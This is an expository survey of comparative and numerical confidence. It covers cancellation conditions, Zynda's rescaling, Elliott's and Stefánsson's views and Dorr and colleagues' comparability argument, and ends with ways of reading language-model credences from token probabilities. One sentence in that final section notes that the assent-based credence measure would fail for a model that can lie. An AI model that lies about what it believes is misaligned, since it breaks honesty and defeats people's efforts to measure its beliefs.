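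Any transitive ranking of unrelated claims, such as "it will rain", "the train will be late" and "the office will be shut", fits some probabilities, because these claims can have any probabilities. Conflicts like the employee's require claims with known logical connections, such as "a or c" and "a or d". If a language model only chooses between answers to unrelated trivia questions, its choices can fail the test only by forming a cycle.

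### One ordering, many probabilities

Even when an ordering passes the test, it may leave the numbers wide open. Consider again the game-show contestant who ranks door A above door B and B above door C, and suppose that she is also more confident in A than in "B or C". This completes her ordering of the eight claims about the doors. Two very different probability functions agree with it:

| | None | C | B | B or C | A | A or C | A or B | Any |
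|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both rows rise from left to right, so they rank all eight claims in the same order. But A is 6 times as likely as C in one row and 16 times as likely in the other. Her ordering allows any probability for A between 0.5 and 1, and any ratio of A's probability to C's above 2. Philosophers disagree about whether such ratios correspond to anything real in her confidence.

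We can picture each assignment of probabilities to the three doors as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one door. The points at which any two claims are equally likely form a line. These lines divide the triangle into twelve regions, and all the points within a region rank the claims the same way. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, uses this kind of map for comparisons between a single possibility and a set of others. With three doors, those comparisons determine the whole ordering.

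An ordering without ties can never determine exact probabilities, because a small enough change to the numbers preserves every strict inequality. Ties can make the probabilities exact. For example, if the contestant were as confident in A as in "B or C", and as confident in B as in C, the only agreeing probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) studies the probability functions that some ordering determines uniquely in this way, and finds that there are few of them for small sets of possibilities but that their number grows rapidly with the size of the set. Savage's partitions also lead to exact numbers, because they add so many comparisons that the region of agreeing probabilities shrinks to a point.

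### Pairs left uncompared

The contestant originally had no opinion on how A compares with "B or C", so no probability function agreed exactly with her ordering. The usual replacement for a single function is the set of all functions that fit the comparisons she does make. These functions can differ in how they rank the pairs she leaves uncompared, whereas all functions that agree with a complete ordering rank the claims the same way.

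A linear program can find the lowest and highest probability that the set allows for each claim. In the contestant's case, A ranges from 1/3 to 1, B from 0 to 1/2 and C from 0 to 1/3. In *Indeterminate Probabilities on Finite Sets*, Nau represents beliefs by such lower and upper probabilities, with added weights for how confident the person is in them. His axioms for preferences between bets omit completeness and weaken transitivity. Ranges alone lose some information. The ranges for A and B overlap, even though every function in the set makes A more likely than B.

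Sometimes all the functions in the set agree on a comparison that the person has not made. Suppose there are four candidates, a, b, c and d, and she is at least as confident in "a or c" as in "b or d", and at least as confident in "a or d" as in "b or c". Adding the two inequalities gives 2p(a) ≥ 2p(b), so every function that respects her opinions makes a at least as likely as b. If she had to compare a with b, the cancellation condition would require her to rank a at least as high. But if she has no opinion about them, the condition does not require her to form one, because the lists balance only if the comparison between a and b appears twice. For her ordering to include every comparison the set implies, we need a stronger condition that allows such repetition. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) draws the same distinction for preferences between actions, where ordinary cancellation is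 enough for complete orderings but incomplete ones require an extended version.

A more modest question is when an incomplete list of comparisons fits any probabilities at all. Mierzewski answers it for a person who makes some strict comparisons (A ≻ B) and some weak ones (A ≽ B). The two kinds are separate, so she can be at least as confident in A as in B without having decided whether she is more confident. Provided she makes at least one strict comparison, some probability function respects them all exactly when this condition holds:

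Suppose that in every possibility, at least as many of B₁, …, Bₙ are true as of A₁, …, Aₙ. If Aᵢ ≻ Bᵢ or Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then Aₙ does not rank above Bₙ.

In terms of tickets, the B bundle always pays at least as much as the A bundle, so she must not favor the A bundle ticket by ticket. Scott's version applies only when the bundles pay equally. Mierzewski's also covers unequal bundles, so it doesn't need Scott's separate assumptions about the impossible claim and the certain claim. For example, with one ticket in each bundle, it rules out being more confident that a will get the job than that a or b will.

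Fishburn solved the problem for strict comparisons alone in 1969. Konek had listed a closely related question as open. In that version, being more confident in A than in B means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Mierzewski's theorem also answers Konek's question, although he acknowledges that a similar condition could be extracted from the 1959 paper with a little work.

### Where comparison turns into arithmetic

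The cancellation condition is stated without numbers, but checking it requires counting and adding, which raises the question of how far comparative reasoning differs from numerical reasoning. Ibeling and colleagues studied this question using a series of formal languages, from one that only allows comparisons between claims to one that allows adding and multiplying their probabilities.

Allowing sums in the language of comparisons makes it more expressive. Probabilities of 2/3 and 3/5 for rain give the same ordering of "rain", "no rain", the certain claim and the impossible one. But rain is exactly as likely as two copies of "no rain" added together only if its probability is 2/3. With sums, for any two different probability functions, some statement is true of one and false of the other. Yet testing whether statements are consistent stays in the same complexity class, and a short, finite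 list of axioms is now enough. The paper therefore suggests that banning explicit addition may be artificial.

Ibeling and colleagues find a more important boundary between addition and multiplication. Koopman's comparisons turn out to be on the far side of it, even though they look purely comparative. To judge rain given black clouds less probable than a late train given a strike is to compare two fractions. Clearing the denominators gives

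p(rain and clouds) × p(strike) < p(late train and strike) × p(clouds)

Such products can force irrational probabilities, which comparisons and sums never do. If "A and B" is exactly as likely as not, and A given B is exactly as likely as B, then p(B)² = 1/2 and p(B) is about 0.707. Testing for consistency also becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which computer scientists conjecture is harder than any NP-complete problem. No products are needed when both sides of every comparison share the same evidence. For example, comparing rain given black clouds with snow given black clouds amounts to comparing "rain and black clouds" with "snow and black clouds".

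Even conditional comparisons may not determine exact numbers. In one of the paper's examples, probabilities of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 for three possibilities produce the same conditional comparisons as 0.69, 0.19 and 0.12. There is also no settled counterpart to Scott's theorem for conditional comparisons yet. Domotor proposed axioms in 1969, but Ibeling and colleagues found an apparent gap in his argument that the axioms are sufficient, and could prove sufficiency only for two possibilities.

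## 2000 to 2025: The dispute over which attitude is basic

Scott's theorem identifies the confidence orderings that match at least one probability function, but it does not settle whether the comparisons explain the numbers or the reverse. Since 2000, some philosophers have defended each answer, and others have rejected both.

Comparativism is attractive partly because it can explain why the numbers assigned to credences seem arbitrary. If someone has a credence of 0.69 in rain, nothing about her state of mind seems to require that number. Elliott's *How to Read a Representor* (2025) quotes Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, who point out that 69 or 732.6 would do just as well in a suitably structured system. For comparativists, the number only marks a place in a ranking. They can also allow for someone who is more confident in rain than in snow, but not by any particular amount.

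Elliott thinks this attraction is weaker than it looks, because the other side also accepts that credences represent something non-numerical. Hardly anyone believes that there are real numbers written in the head. The two sides disagree about whether credences represent anything more than comparisons of confidence.

Stefánsson (2016) defends the claim that comparisons, unlike numerical degrees of belief, are primitive and psychologically real. He also applies this to probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the rules of probability, and argues that the fundamental norm constrains comparisons, not numbers. On his view, the employee whose opinions about five candidates violated the cancellation condition would have made her mistake in the comparisons themselves, and the fact that no probabilities fit her ordering would only be a sign of that mistake.

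### Zynda's scale

Much of the debate goes back to an example from the philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) about expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. A person's utilities are numbers that represent how much she values outcomes. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her probability for that outcome. According to the theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

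Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1, so his scale runs from 1 to 10. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain. She can choose a sure prize with a utility of 6.8, or a gamble that gives her a prize with a utility of 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 7, so she takes it. On Zynda's scale, rain gets 7.3 and no rain gets 3.7. With these numbers, the usual formula gives the sure prize 74.8 and the gamble 73, which would reverse her choice. But Zynda also changed the formula. For each possibility, his version multiplies the utility by the number on his scale and then subtracts the utility once. The gamble now gets 73 − 10 = 63 and the sure prize gets 74.8 − 13.6 = 61.2. Both values are nine times the original expected utilities, so she still takes the gamble.

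The two descriptions always lead to the same choices. But she is more than twice as confident in rain as in no rain on the usual scale, and slightly less than twice as confident on Zynda's. Zynda suggested that we might treat only what the two scales share as real, which would make degree of belief purely ordinal.

Elliott accepts the example but not the suggestion. He points out that, with a suitable formula, some scales do not even preserve the order of the claims. For example, a scale could measure doubt by replacing each probability p with 1 − p, and the formula could convert it back. This leads to the same choices but reverses the ranking of the claims. If only what all workable scales share were real, the ordering would not be real either, and comparativism would fail along with numerical credence. Lengths raise the same issue. We could assign numbers to rods so that laying two end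 to end multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, but nobody concludes that it is meaningless to call one rod twice as long as another.

Zynda's example shows that we choose the scale and the formula together, but not that ratios of confidence are meaningless once we have chosen them. Stefánsson at first counted Zynda's scale as acceptable, but later decided that an acceptable scale must preserve ratios. It is still an open question how to tell a mere change of notation from a different psychological theory, and a draft paper, *Realism and representations in decision theory*, proposes a test.

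### What "twice as confident" could mean

If ratios of confidence are meaningful, comparativists have to explain them using the confidence ordering. A single comparison has no degrees, so being three times as confident in rain as in snow must consist in several comparisons. Suppose a person finds the hundred tickets in a lottery equally likely to win. She is as confident in rain as in the claim that one of tickets 1 to 60 will win, and as confident in snow as in the claim that one of tickets 1 to 20 will. Tickets 1 to 60 divide into three groups of 20, and she finds a win from any one group as likely as snow. Stefánsson's answer, as Elliott sets it out, is that her being three times as confident in rain amounts to facts like these. The 3 is the number of groups, so it does not depend on the scale. On Zynda's scale, rain would get 6.4 and snow 2.8, but there would still be three groups.

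The answer works only if there are enough copies, so Stefánsson assumes that any two claims above the bottom of the ordering each match a group of parts from the same equal division, as rain and snow do here. Savage's coin tosses would supply such divisions, but an agent with few opinions may not have any.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in a short note published in 1931. He wrote that to believe something to the extent of 2/3 is most naturally to have the same degree of belief in it as in "P or Q", when you think P, Q and R equally likely and know that exactly one of them is true. Elliott developed this remark into a theory because it assumes so little about the person's other opinions. The usual comparativist theory assumes that her whole confidence ordering fits some probabilities, while Ramsey's approach requires only that she regard some set of alternatives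 as equally likely and be as confident in the proposition as in a disjunction of some of them.

Elliott made two changes to the recipe. First, the parts do not have to be logically incompatible, as long as the person has no confidence at all that two of them are true together. Second, she can apply the recipe repeatedly, which gives credences to options she does not consider equally likely. If she is as confident in door A as in "B or C", and as confident in B as in C, then A is one of two equal parts of the whole and gets a credence of 1/2. Halving the rest gives B and C 1/4 each. Elliott proves that comparativists cannot weaken the conditions on the ordering any further than he does if they want to keep the analogy with mass.

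Comparisons between people are a harder case. Suppose Ann is more confident that it will rain than Bob is. Neither person's ordering includes the other's opinions. For each of them, we could find a lottery ticket whose winning seems as likely to them as rain, but this helps only if Ann and Bob are equally confident that any given ticket will win, which is another comparison between people. Stefánsson proposed an explanation of such comparisons. Elliott argues that it is inadequate and that we should understand confidence as a dimensionless quantity, like a Mach number, which gives an aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and so has no unit.

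One way to do this, also due to Ramsey, starts from preferences. Suppose Ann values a day at the beach as much as a gamble that gives her a week in Rome if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the day at the beach lies seven tenths of the way from nothing to Rome on her scale of value, her credence in rain is 0.7. The units of her values cancel out, as do the units of Bob's, so we can compare their credences directly.

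### Two beliefs with one ordering

Some orderings fit widely different probabilities, and Elliott thinks that this matters. Suppose that Ann has a credence of 0.6 in rain and Bob has 0.9, and that they have no opinions about anything else. Both rank the certain claim first, then rain, then no rain, then the impossible claim. Each can choose between a bet that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £2 if it does not. If they value money in proportion to its amount, the first bet is worth 60p to Ann and the second 80p, so she bets against rain. The same bets are worth 90p and 20p to Bob, so he bets on rain. Comparativism implies that Ann and Bob have the same beliefs, whereas standard decision theory explains their choices by a difference in their beliefs.

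A comparativist might answer that their sense of a further difference is an illusion, as when people think that 30 °C is twice as hot as 15 °C, but that doesn't explain the choices. A better answer is that real people, unlike Ann and Bob as described, also have opinions about coins and lotteries, and these would distinguish Bob from Ann. Bob would be more confident in rain than in one of tickets 1 to 80 winning, and Ann would be less confident. This answer seems right for most adults, but it makes having a credence of 0.6 in rain depend on having opinions about something like a lottery. It implies, oddly, that a person who had never considered any such thing could not be only slightly more confident in rain than in no rain.

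Comparativists can also question the decision theory. Theories of rational choice idealize in many ways, for example by treating people as aware of every possibility, and their use of more than an ordering may be another idealization. Elliott replies that some possible agent could have full awareness, though it is unrealistic for us, whereas a comparativist has to say that the difference between Ann and Bob would be meaningless for any agent. He adds that theories of evidence and disagreement also distinguish between credences that share an ordering. The mathematician Terrence Fine showed in 1973 that comparisons alone can handle some decisions, but Elliott notes that there is still no adequate general theory that uses only comparisons.

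A related worry applies even to people whose orderings fit only one probability function. A sceptic might think that nobody should be completely certain of anything, even "it will rain or it will not". She ranks this claim at the top, like everyone else, but acts as if her credence in it were 0.99. Offered a bet that wins £100 if the claim is true and loses £1,000 if it is false, she would rather have £90, because the bet's expected value to her is 0.99 × £100 − 0.01 × £1,000 = £89. A person who is certain of the claim and takes the bet has the same ordering as she does. A comparativist therefore has to call the sceptic certain too, and her choice irrational. It seems more natural to say that she has a strange belief and acts sensibly on it.

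### Ratios that depend on choices

If an ordering does not always determine ratios of confidence, something else must make those ratios meaningful. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, an undated manuscript, argues that in some cases they are meaningful at least partly because of how confidence and preference interact.

In a race between three horses, Red, Blue and Green, a bettor is as confident that Red will win as that Blue or Green will, and more confident in Blue than in Green. Her credences for Red, Blue and Green could be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8, since both fit this ordering. With the first credences, she would exchange a prize on Blue for a prize on Green at least twice as large, measured in utility, but with the second it would have to be at least three times as large. The ratio between her credences in Blue and Green therefore has a definite meaning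 as a rate of exchange, although her ordering doesn't determine it.

Koopman's conditional comparisons distinguish these two sets of credences, but they do not distinguish 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8 from 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10, which would put the rate of exchange at four.

The manuscript compares ratios of confidence with ratios of density. Counting copies explains ratios of mass but not ratios of density, because two copies of a brick are as dense as one. We have to explain ratios of density in terms of mass and volume. Similarly, doubling someone's confidence in a possibility doubles the weight its outcomes have in her decisions, and this may be all that "twice as confident" means.

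If that is right, comparativism cannot be true of every agent. The manuscript allows that comparisons might still account for the credences of someone with a rich enough ordering. But for the bettor, a comparativist would have to add something to the comparisons. Some philosophers add judgments about which claims are independent of each other. The manuscript objects that we need a separate reason to believe in these additions, since preferences already explain the ratios.

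The argument treats confidence as a real psychological quantity that helps to cause preferences, just as mass is real even though we learn about it from scales. So it does not make preference more basic than confidence either. It depends on expected utility theory, so a comparativist who rejects that theory can resist the argument. I don't think rejecting the theory is easy, because so much else in the study of choice rests on something like expected utility.

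### People who break the rules

Many people's comparisons are inconsistent, unlike those of the agents discussed so far. In one experiment, people read about a woman called Linda, and a large proportion judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. No probabilities fit this judgment. Every bank teller either is or isn't active in the movement, so the probability that Linda is a bank teller who isn't active in it would have to be negative.

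Even careful people break the axioms, because following them requires perfect logic. Whenever one claim implies another, a person must be at least as confident in the second as in the first. For example, 391 is 17 times 23, so a person must be at least as confident that the number of tiles on a floor is not prime as that it is 391. Someone who has not noticed that 391 has these factors could easily be more confident that the number is 391.

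Elliott considers it obvious that people whose confidence orderings are inconsistent can still be much more confident in one thing than in another, or twice as confident. Comparativists who explain ratios of confidence by assuming a consistent ordering cannot account for this. They could deny that people are inconsistent, or that inconsistent people have ratios of confidence, but Elliott finds neither very plausible.

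A more technical reply adds impossible situations to the space of possibilities. If we include one in which Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller, probabilities can fit the judgment about her. Elliott objects that this breaks the analogy with mass. To represent every possible confusion, we would need so many impossible situations that most sets of them would not correspond to anything a person could believe. We could then no longer combine two claims into a new one, as we combine two objects on a scale, so we could not count copies.

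He therefore prefers to weaken the axioms, which was the purpose of developing Ramsey's remark, but this has limits too. Suppose someone is equally confident in every ticket across two lotteries, one red and one blue. By mistake, she is as confident in rain as she is that one of 100 particular red tickets will win, and also as confident in rain as she is that one of 101 particular blue tickets will. Counting copies then makes her both 100 times and 101 times as confident in rain as in a single ticket, which even the weakened axioms rule out.

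If someone treats 101 blue tickets and 100 red ones as equal, comparativists could find the consistent ordering closest to hers and take the ratios from that. This seems reasonable for so small a mistake, but the repaired ordering ranks the blue tickets above the red ones, while she treats the two groups as equal and may well bet accordingly. Opponents of comparativism can describe such mistakes more easily, because they can use numbers that break the rules of probability. For example, a credence of 0.3 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.4 that she is a feminist bank teller can accurately describe someone who has made a mistake.

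If someone is more confident in A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A, no numbers can represent these comparisons, even numbers that don't add up as probabilities do. Elliott uses such circles to construct an argument on comparativists' behalf. Degrees of belief must have an order, so they can't produce a circle. If circles are possible, a person can have comparisons that no degrees of belief could explain. Elliott is inclined to agree that degrees are not the more basic attitude, but he doesn't think it follows that comparisons are. Both might depend on something else, such as the person's whole system of beliefs.

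### Whether there are gaps

Many philosophers agree with Keynes that people have gaps in their comparisons, as his walker does under black clouds and a high barometer.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl deny this in *Consequences of comparability* (2021). They hold that everyone, rational or not, has an exact credence in every claim they have any confidence in. Their argument begins with ordinary words such as "difficult" and "tasty". If algebra is no more difficult than geometry, it seems to follow that geometry is at least as difficult as algebra. They think the best explanation of such inferences is a general principle of logic, which they call Comparability. Under this principle, if two things can each be compared with anything at all in some respect, one ranks at least as high as the other in that respect.

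They then apply the principle to "confident", including comparisons between different people. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every fraction from 0 to 1, somebody could have exactly that credence in something. For example, a person who knows that a ball will come from an urn with three red balls and seven green ones can have a credence of 0.3 in red.
2. By Comparability, Keynes's walker is more confident in rain than such a person is in red, or less confident, or equally confident. The same holds for every other fraction.
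3. The fractions that lie below her confidence and those that lie above it leave room for exactly one real number between them.
4. That number does everything we could ask of a measure of her confidence, so it is her credence.

This resembles the method of matching rain with lottery tickets, except that the walker doesn't need opinions about a lottery, because other possible people have them. Savage assumed completeness as a condition on a person's preferences, whereas for Dorr and colleagues it follows from the meaning of "more confident".

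The conclusion strikes most philosophers as absurd, because nothing seems to make the walker's credence 0.75 and not 0.75001. Dorr and colleagues reply that it may be vague which number is her credence, as it is vague how few hairs make a man bald. They also think that people confuse not knowing their credence with not having one. The walker may look inward, find no number, and wrongly conclude that there isn't one. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that their opponents could run the argument in reverse and reject Comparability because the conclusion seems absurd. The strength of the argument depends on whether the logic of everyday words is a good guide to the structure of the mind. I doubt that it is when the words are as loose as "confident".

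Transitivity is part of the same logic. If Dorr and colleagues are right, nobody can be more confident in A than in B, in B than in C, and in C than in A. On their view, a person who gives these answers is not reporting a real circle of confidence, so the argument for comparativism from such circles fails. Their view does not refute comparativism, however, because they obtain the number from comparisons, as a comparativist would. But these include comparisons between people, which Elliott says comparativists cannot explain.

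Timothy Williamson has questioned whether "confident" expresses credence. Suppose you think horse 7 has a somewhat better chance than any other horse in a large field. You might still truthfully say "I have no confidence that horse 7 will win." Williamson concludes that you are then not more confident in horse 7 than in horse 6, although your credence in horse 7 is higher. If he is right, people are not reporting their subjective probabilities when they say how confident they are, and ranking propositions by those statements need not give the same order as ranking them by credence.

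Dorr and colleagues answer that "no confidence" is like "no interest in your explanations", where we treat a small amount as none. We usually apply a stricter standard to comparatives, so someone who is a thousandth of a millimeter taller than her brother is taller than he is. This is a good answer to the claim about meaning, but in practice, if you ask somebody which horse she is more confident in and she applies the looser standard, she may say "neither" even though her credences differ.

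### Reading a set of probabilities

Philosophers who accept gaps usually represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Elliott shows that comparativists have interpreted these sets in different ways, sometimes reaching different conclusions about what the person believes.

In his example, a magician hands Sally a coin that may be biased in either direction to any extent. She considers whether it will land heads on the next toss, and whether it will land heads on both of the next two. Each function in her set represents a possible bias. For example, a function that gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.5 gives heads on both tosses 0.25. Every function makes heads on the next toss more likely than heads on both, except the two for a coin that always or never lands heads, which make them equally likely.

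| Comparisons treated as basic | Sally is more confident in A than in B if | Result for one head and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| "At least as confident" | Every function makes A at least as likely as B, and some function makes it likelier | She is more confident in one head |
| "More confident" and "equally confident" | Every function makes A likelier | She cannot compare them |
| "At least as confident" and "more confident" | Every function makes A likelier | She is at least as confident in one head, but neither more nor equally confident |

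The top row's reading is the most common. Eva adopted the middle row's in 2019, and Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield seem to favor the bottom row's. On Eva's reading, Sally cannot compare the claim that two heads come up with the claim that the first toss lands heads, which is awkward because the former implies the latter.

On any of these readings, two sets that yield the same comparisons represent the same beliefs. Elliott objects for the same reason as in the case of Ann and Bob. One set might give rain probabilities from 0.55 to 0.6 and another from 0.9 to 0.95. Both make rain likelier than no rain, but the well-known decision theories for sets of probabilities recommend different bets for the two sets. He proposes that a set's role in our best theories of choice and learning determines what it represents. Comparisons and degrees of belief would then both be partial descriptions of one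 overall state. He does not claim to have refuted comparativism, and says that a better decision theory built on comparisons could change his conclusion.

### Learning from evidence

A theory of belief also has to explain how people should change their minds. With credences, the standard rule is conditionalization. When a person learns E, her new credence in A becomes her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. Eva's *Comparative Learning* deals with the same problem for someone who only has comparisons. Conditionalization divides every credence by the same number, which makes no difference to their order, so there is a matching rule without numbers:

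After learning E, an agent should rank A at least as high as B exactly when it previously ranked "A and E" at least as high as "B and E".

Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and you are more confident that it landed on 1, 2 or 3 than on 4 or 5. You then learn that it landed on 3 or higher. This leaves only 3 from the first claim but both 4 and 5 from the second, so you should now be more confident in the second. The rule also works for people who have no view on how some claims compare, but evidence can add to the comparisons they have no view on. For example, if you rank rain above snow, but have no view on how "rain and a late train" compares with "snow and a late train", learning that the train is late will leave you without a view on how rain compares with snow.

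The rule gives the new ordering, but not whether the evidence supports a claim. These two assignments of probabilities rank all sixteen claims about rain and the train in the same way:

| | Rain, late train | Rain, train on time | Dry, late train | Dry, train on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With the first, news of a late train leaves the probability of rain at 0.7. With the second, the news raises it from 0.63 to about 0.67. This illustrates a general fact that Elliott cites against comparativism, that ordinary comparisons cannot define independence. A comparativist could respond by taking Koopman's conditional comparisons as basic. These distinguish the two cases because they include comparisons between rain given a late train and rain given nothing in particular.

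### What each side would need to see

If comparativism is right, nothing about an agent's beliefs makes a difference beyond the comparisons the agent would make, including comparisons with lottery tickets. Two agents with the same comparisons and the same values should make the same choices, respond in the same way to evidence, and agree about which claims are much more likely than others. An agent's numerical credences should also be no more precise than its comparisons allow. If an agent cannot rank rain against any group of between 20 and 70 tickets, but consistently bets as if rain had a probability of exactly 0.45, that number must come from something other than the comparisons.

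Opponents of comparativism would need to find agents like Ann and Bob, whose comparisons match but whose choices differ. A single difference would prove little, because one of the agents might dislike risk or care less about money. The choices would have to differ across many bets with different prizes, in a pattern that one difference in credence explains better than any difference in values. The pattern would also have to persist after we asked for more comparisons, since a comparativist can always suspect that we missed one on which the agents differ.

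The important cases for Dorr and colleagues are those in which an agent reports no opinion. If there is a hidden fact about which of two claims she is more confident in, we might expect her to favor the same one whenever we make her choose, and a small piece of evidence to sway her if she is almost equally confident in both. If she does not consistently favor one and small pieces of evidence do not sway her, a real gap in her comparative confidence is the simpler explanation. Dorr and colleagues could still reply that it is vague which claim she favors, so this would not settle the matter.

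All these tests are easier to apply to agents who want things. Much of the case against comparativism depends on how people act on their confidence when they have something to gain or lose. If an agent only answers questions, and we have no reason to think it cares about any outcome, we can't use its preferences to find ratios of confidence that its comparisons leave open. Opponents of comparativism would have to show that numerical credences help produce the agent's answers in some other way, and comparativists would have to show that comparisons produce them.

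## 2024 to 2026: Credences read from token probabilities

The most direct way to find a language model's credences would be to read them from its token probabilities. These are probabilities of the next piece of text, so researchers need a rule for turning them into credences in claims. If this worked, the model's confidence ordering would follow from the numbers, and nobody would need to ask it for comparisons.

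In *Are language models rational?* (2024, revised November 2025), Thomas Hofweber and three co-authors proposed such a rule, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The rule is to ask the model a question such as "Is it the case that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and measure how likely it is to agree. They build the definition in three steps.

The simplest version takes the probability of "yes" as the credence. This is too low, because the model could also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". Researchers could force it to choose between "yes" and "no", but they would have to change the prompt or the model to do so, and Hofweber and his co-authors want a method that applies to any model as it is. They therefore add up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement, and call the total as(p), where p is the claim. This is still too low if the model sometimes avoids the question,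 for example by replying that an AI cannot comment on such matters. The last step leaves those replies out. If ds(p) is the total probability of all the replies that express disagreement, the credence is

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, other forms of agreement 0.1, "no" 0.2, and evasive replies 0.2. The first step gives 0.5, the second adds the other forms of agreement to get 0.6, and the third excludes evasive replies to get 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Listing every form of agreement is impractical, so the paper also offers an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

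These numbers need not obey the rules of probability. The model answers a separate question about whether Fincher did *not* direct the film, and its credence in that might be 0.4, so the two credences would add up to 1.15. Hofweber and colleagues accept this because they think a definition of credence should allow irrational credences.

### Which models have credences

They do not think that every language model has beliefs for the formula to measure. A false belief is defective even if it is useful. But if developers train a model only to continue text, its internal states do their job whenever they help predict the text, even if they misrepresent the world. The paper concludes that such a model generally has no beliefs. Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If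 the raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for, and those states can count as beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text selected for being true might have the same effect.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that models of this kind ought to have credences that obey the rules of probability, for the same reason people should. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it rained yesterday and 0.5 that it didn't. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This model scores 0.34 if it rained and 0.74 if it didn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would have scored 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules, there are others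 that are more accurate in every case.

The paper acknowledges that its proposal covers only what it calls revealed belief. The formula measures what the model would say, so it would fail for a model that can lie.

### Keeling and Street's doubts

Also in 2024, Keeling and Street considered essentially the same formula and rejected it. Their objection is part of a wider argument about what researchers mean by a model's confidence, whether such confidence exists, and whether anyone can measure it.

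They first argue that researchers mean talk of a model's confidence literally. Such talk can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and logic, not just in claims about which token comes next. Nor does it refer only to useful numbers that a model can produce without having any attitude behind them. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence is something more than those numbers.

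Keeling and Street are undecided on whether this confidence exists. Credences might best explain some abilities, such as navigating a place the model knows only from text, but statistical patterns in language might also explain them. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but the underlying attitude might not be a belief, or might not come in degrees.

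Third, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not track them. A stated number comes from a random draw, so the model might have stated another. Repeated sampling deals with that, but the results depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, which makes the token probabilities more extreme when low and more even when high. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequencies of answers should reflect credences.

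Changing the temperature does fairly little harm if we care only about how claims are ranked. With the yes-or-no approximation, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of "yes" against "no". A credence of 0.7 becomes about 0.84 and one of 0.6 becomes about 0.69, so the first claim still ranks above the second.

Their objections to the formula are harder to answer. It leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the claim as much as "yes" and "no" do. If these replies count, it is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies deliberately. They think a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and this standard would be partly circular if the reply helped to determine the credence. That is a reasonable motive, but excluding the replies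 can produce strange results. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and "that's doubtful" 0.97, the formula gives it a credence of about 0.67.

The other objection is that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask the same thing but can produce different probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make stability under rewording a condition for measuring belief. They allow that this stability comes in degrees, as it does for people. On that view, small differences between the two probabilities would be tolerable, but large ones would leave no good reason to call either number the model's credence.

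### Predicting text, choosing a response and estimating the world

A model's token probabilities may also differ from its credences because training gave those probabilities a different purpose. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three tasks that researchers often confuse. A biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates the difference.

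- **Predicting text.** The model continues a sentence such as "The coin landed on". Its probabilities should match how often people write "heads" there, whatever the coin does.
- **Choosing a response.** The model has to predict the next toss. It will be right 60% of the time if it always says "heads", but only 52% of the time if it says "heads" in 60% of cases. The best probability for "heads" is therefore 1.
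- **Estimating the world.** The model has to give the chance of heads, and the right answer is 60%.

The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and text is a biased sample of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Later stages teach the model to choose good responses. Raters' feedback rewards individual answers, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities.

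Researchers usually call a model overconfident when its token probabilities exceed its accuracy. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, because the probability of giving an answer is not meant to equal the probability that the answer is correct. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its reply, which the conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls the only theoretically sound method. They concede that models often do this badly, but they think better training can fix it.

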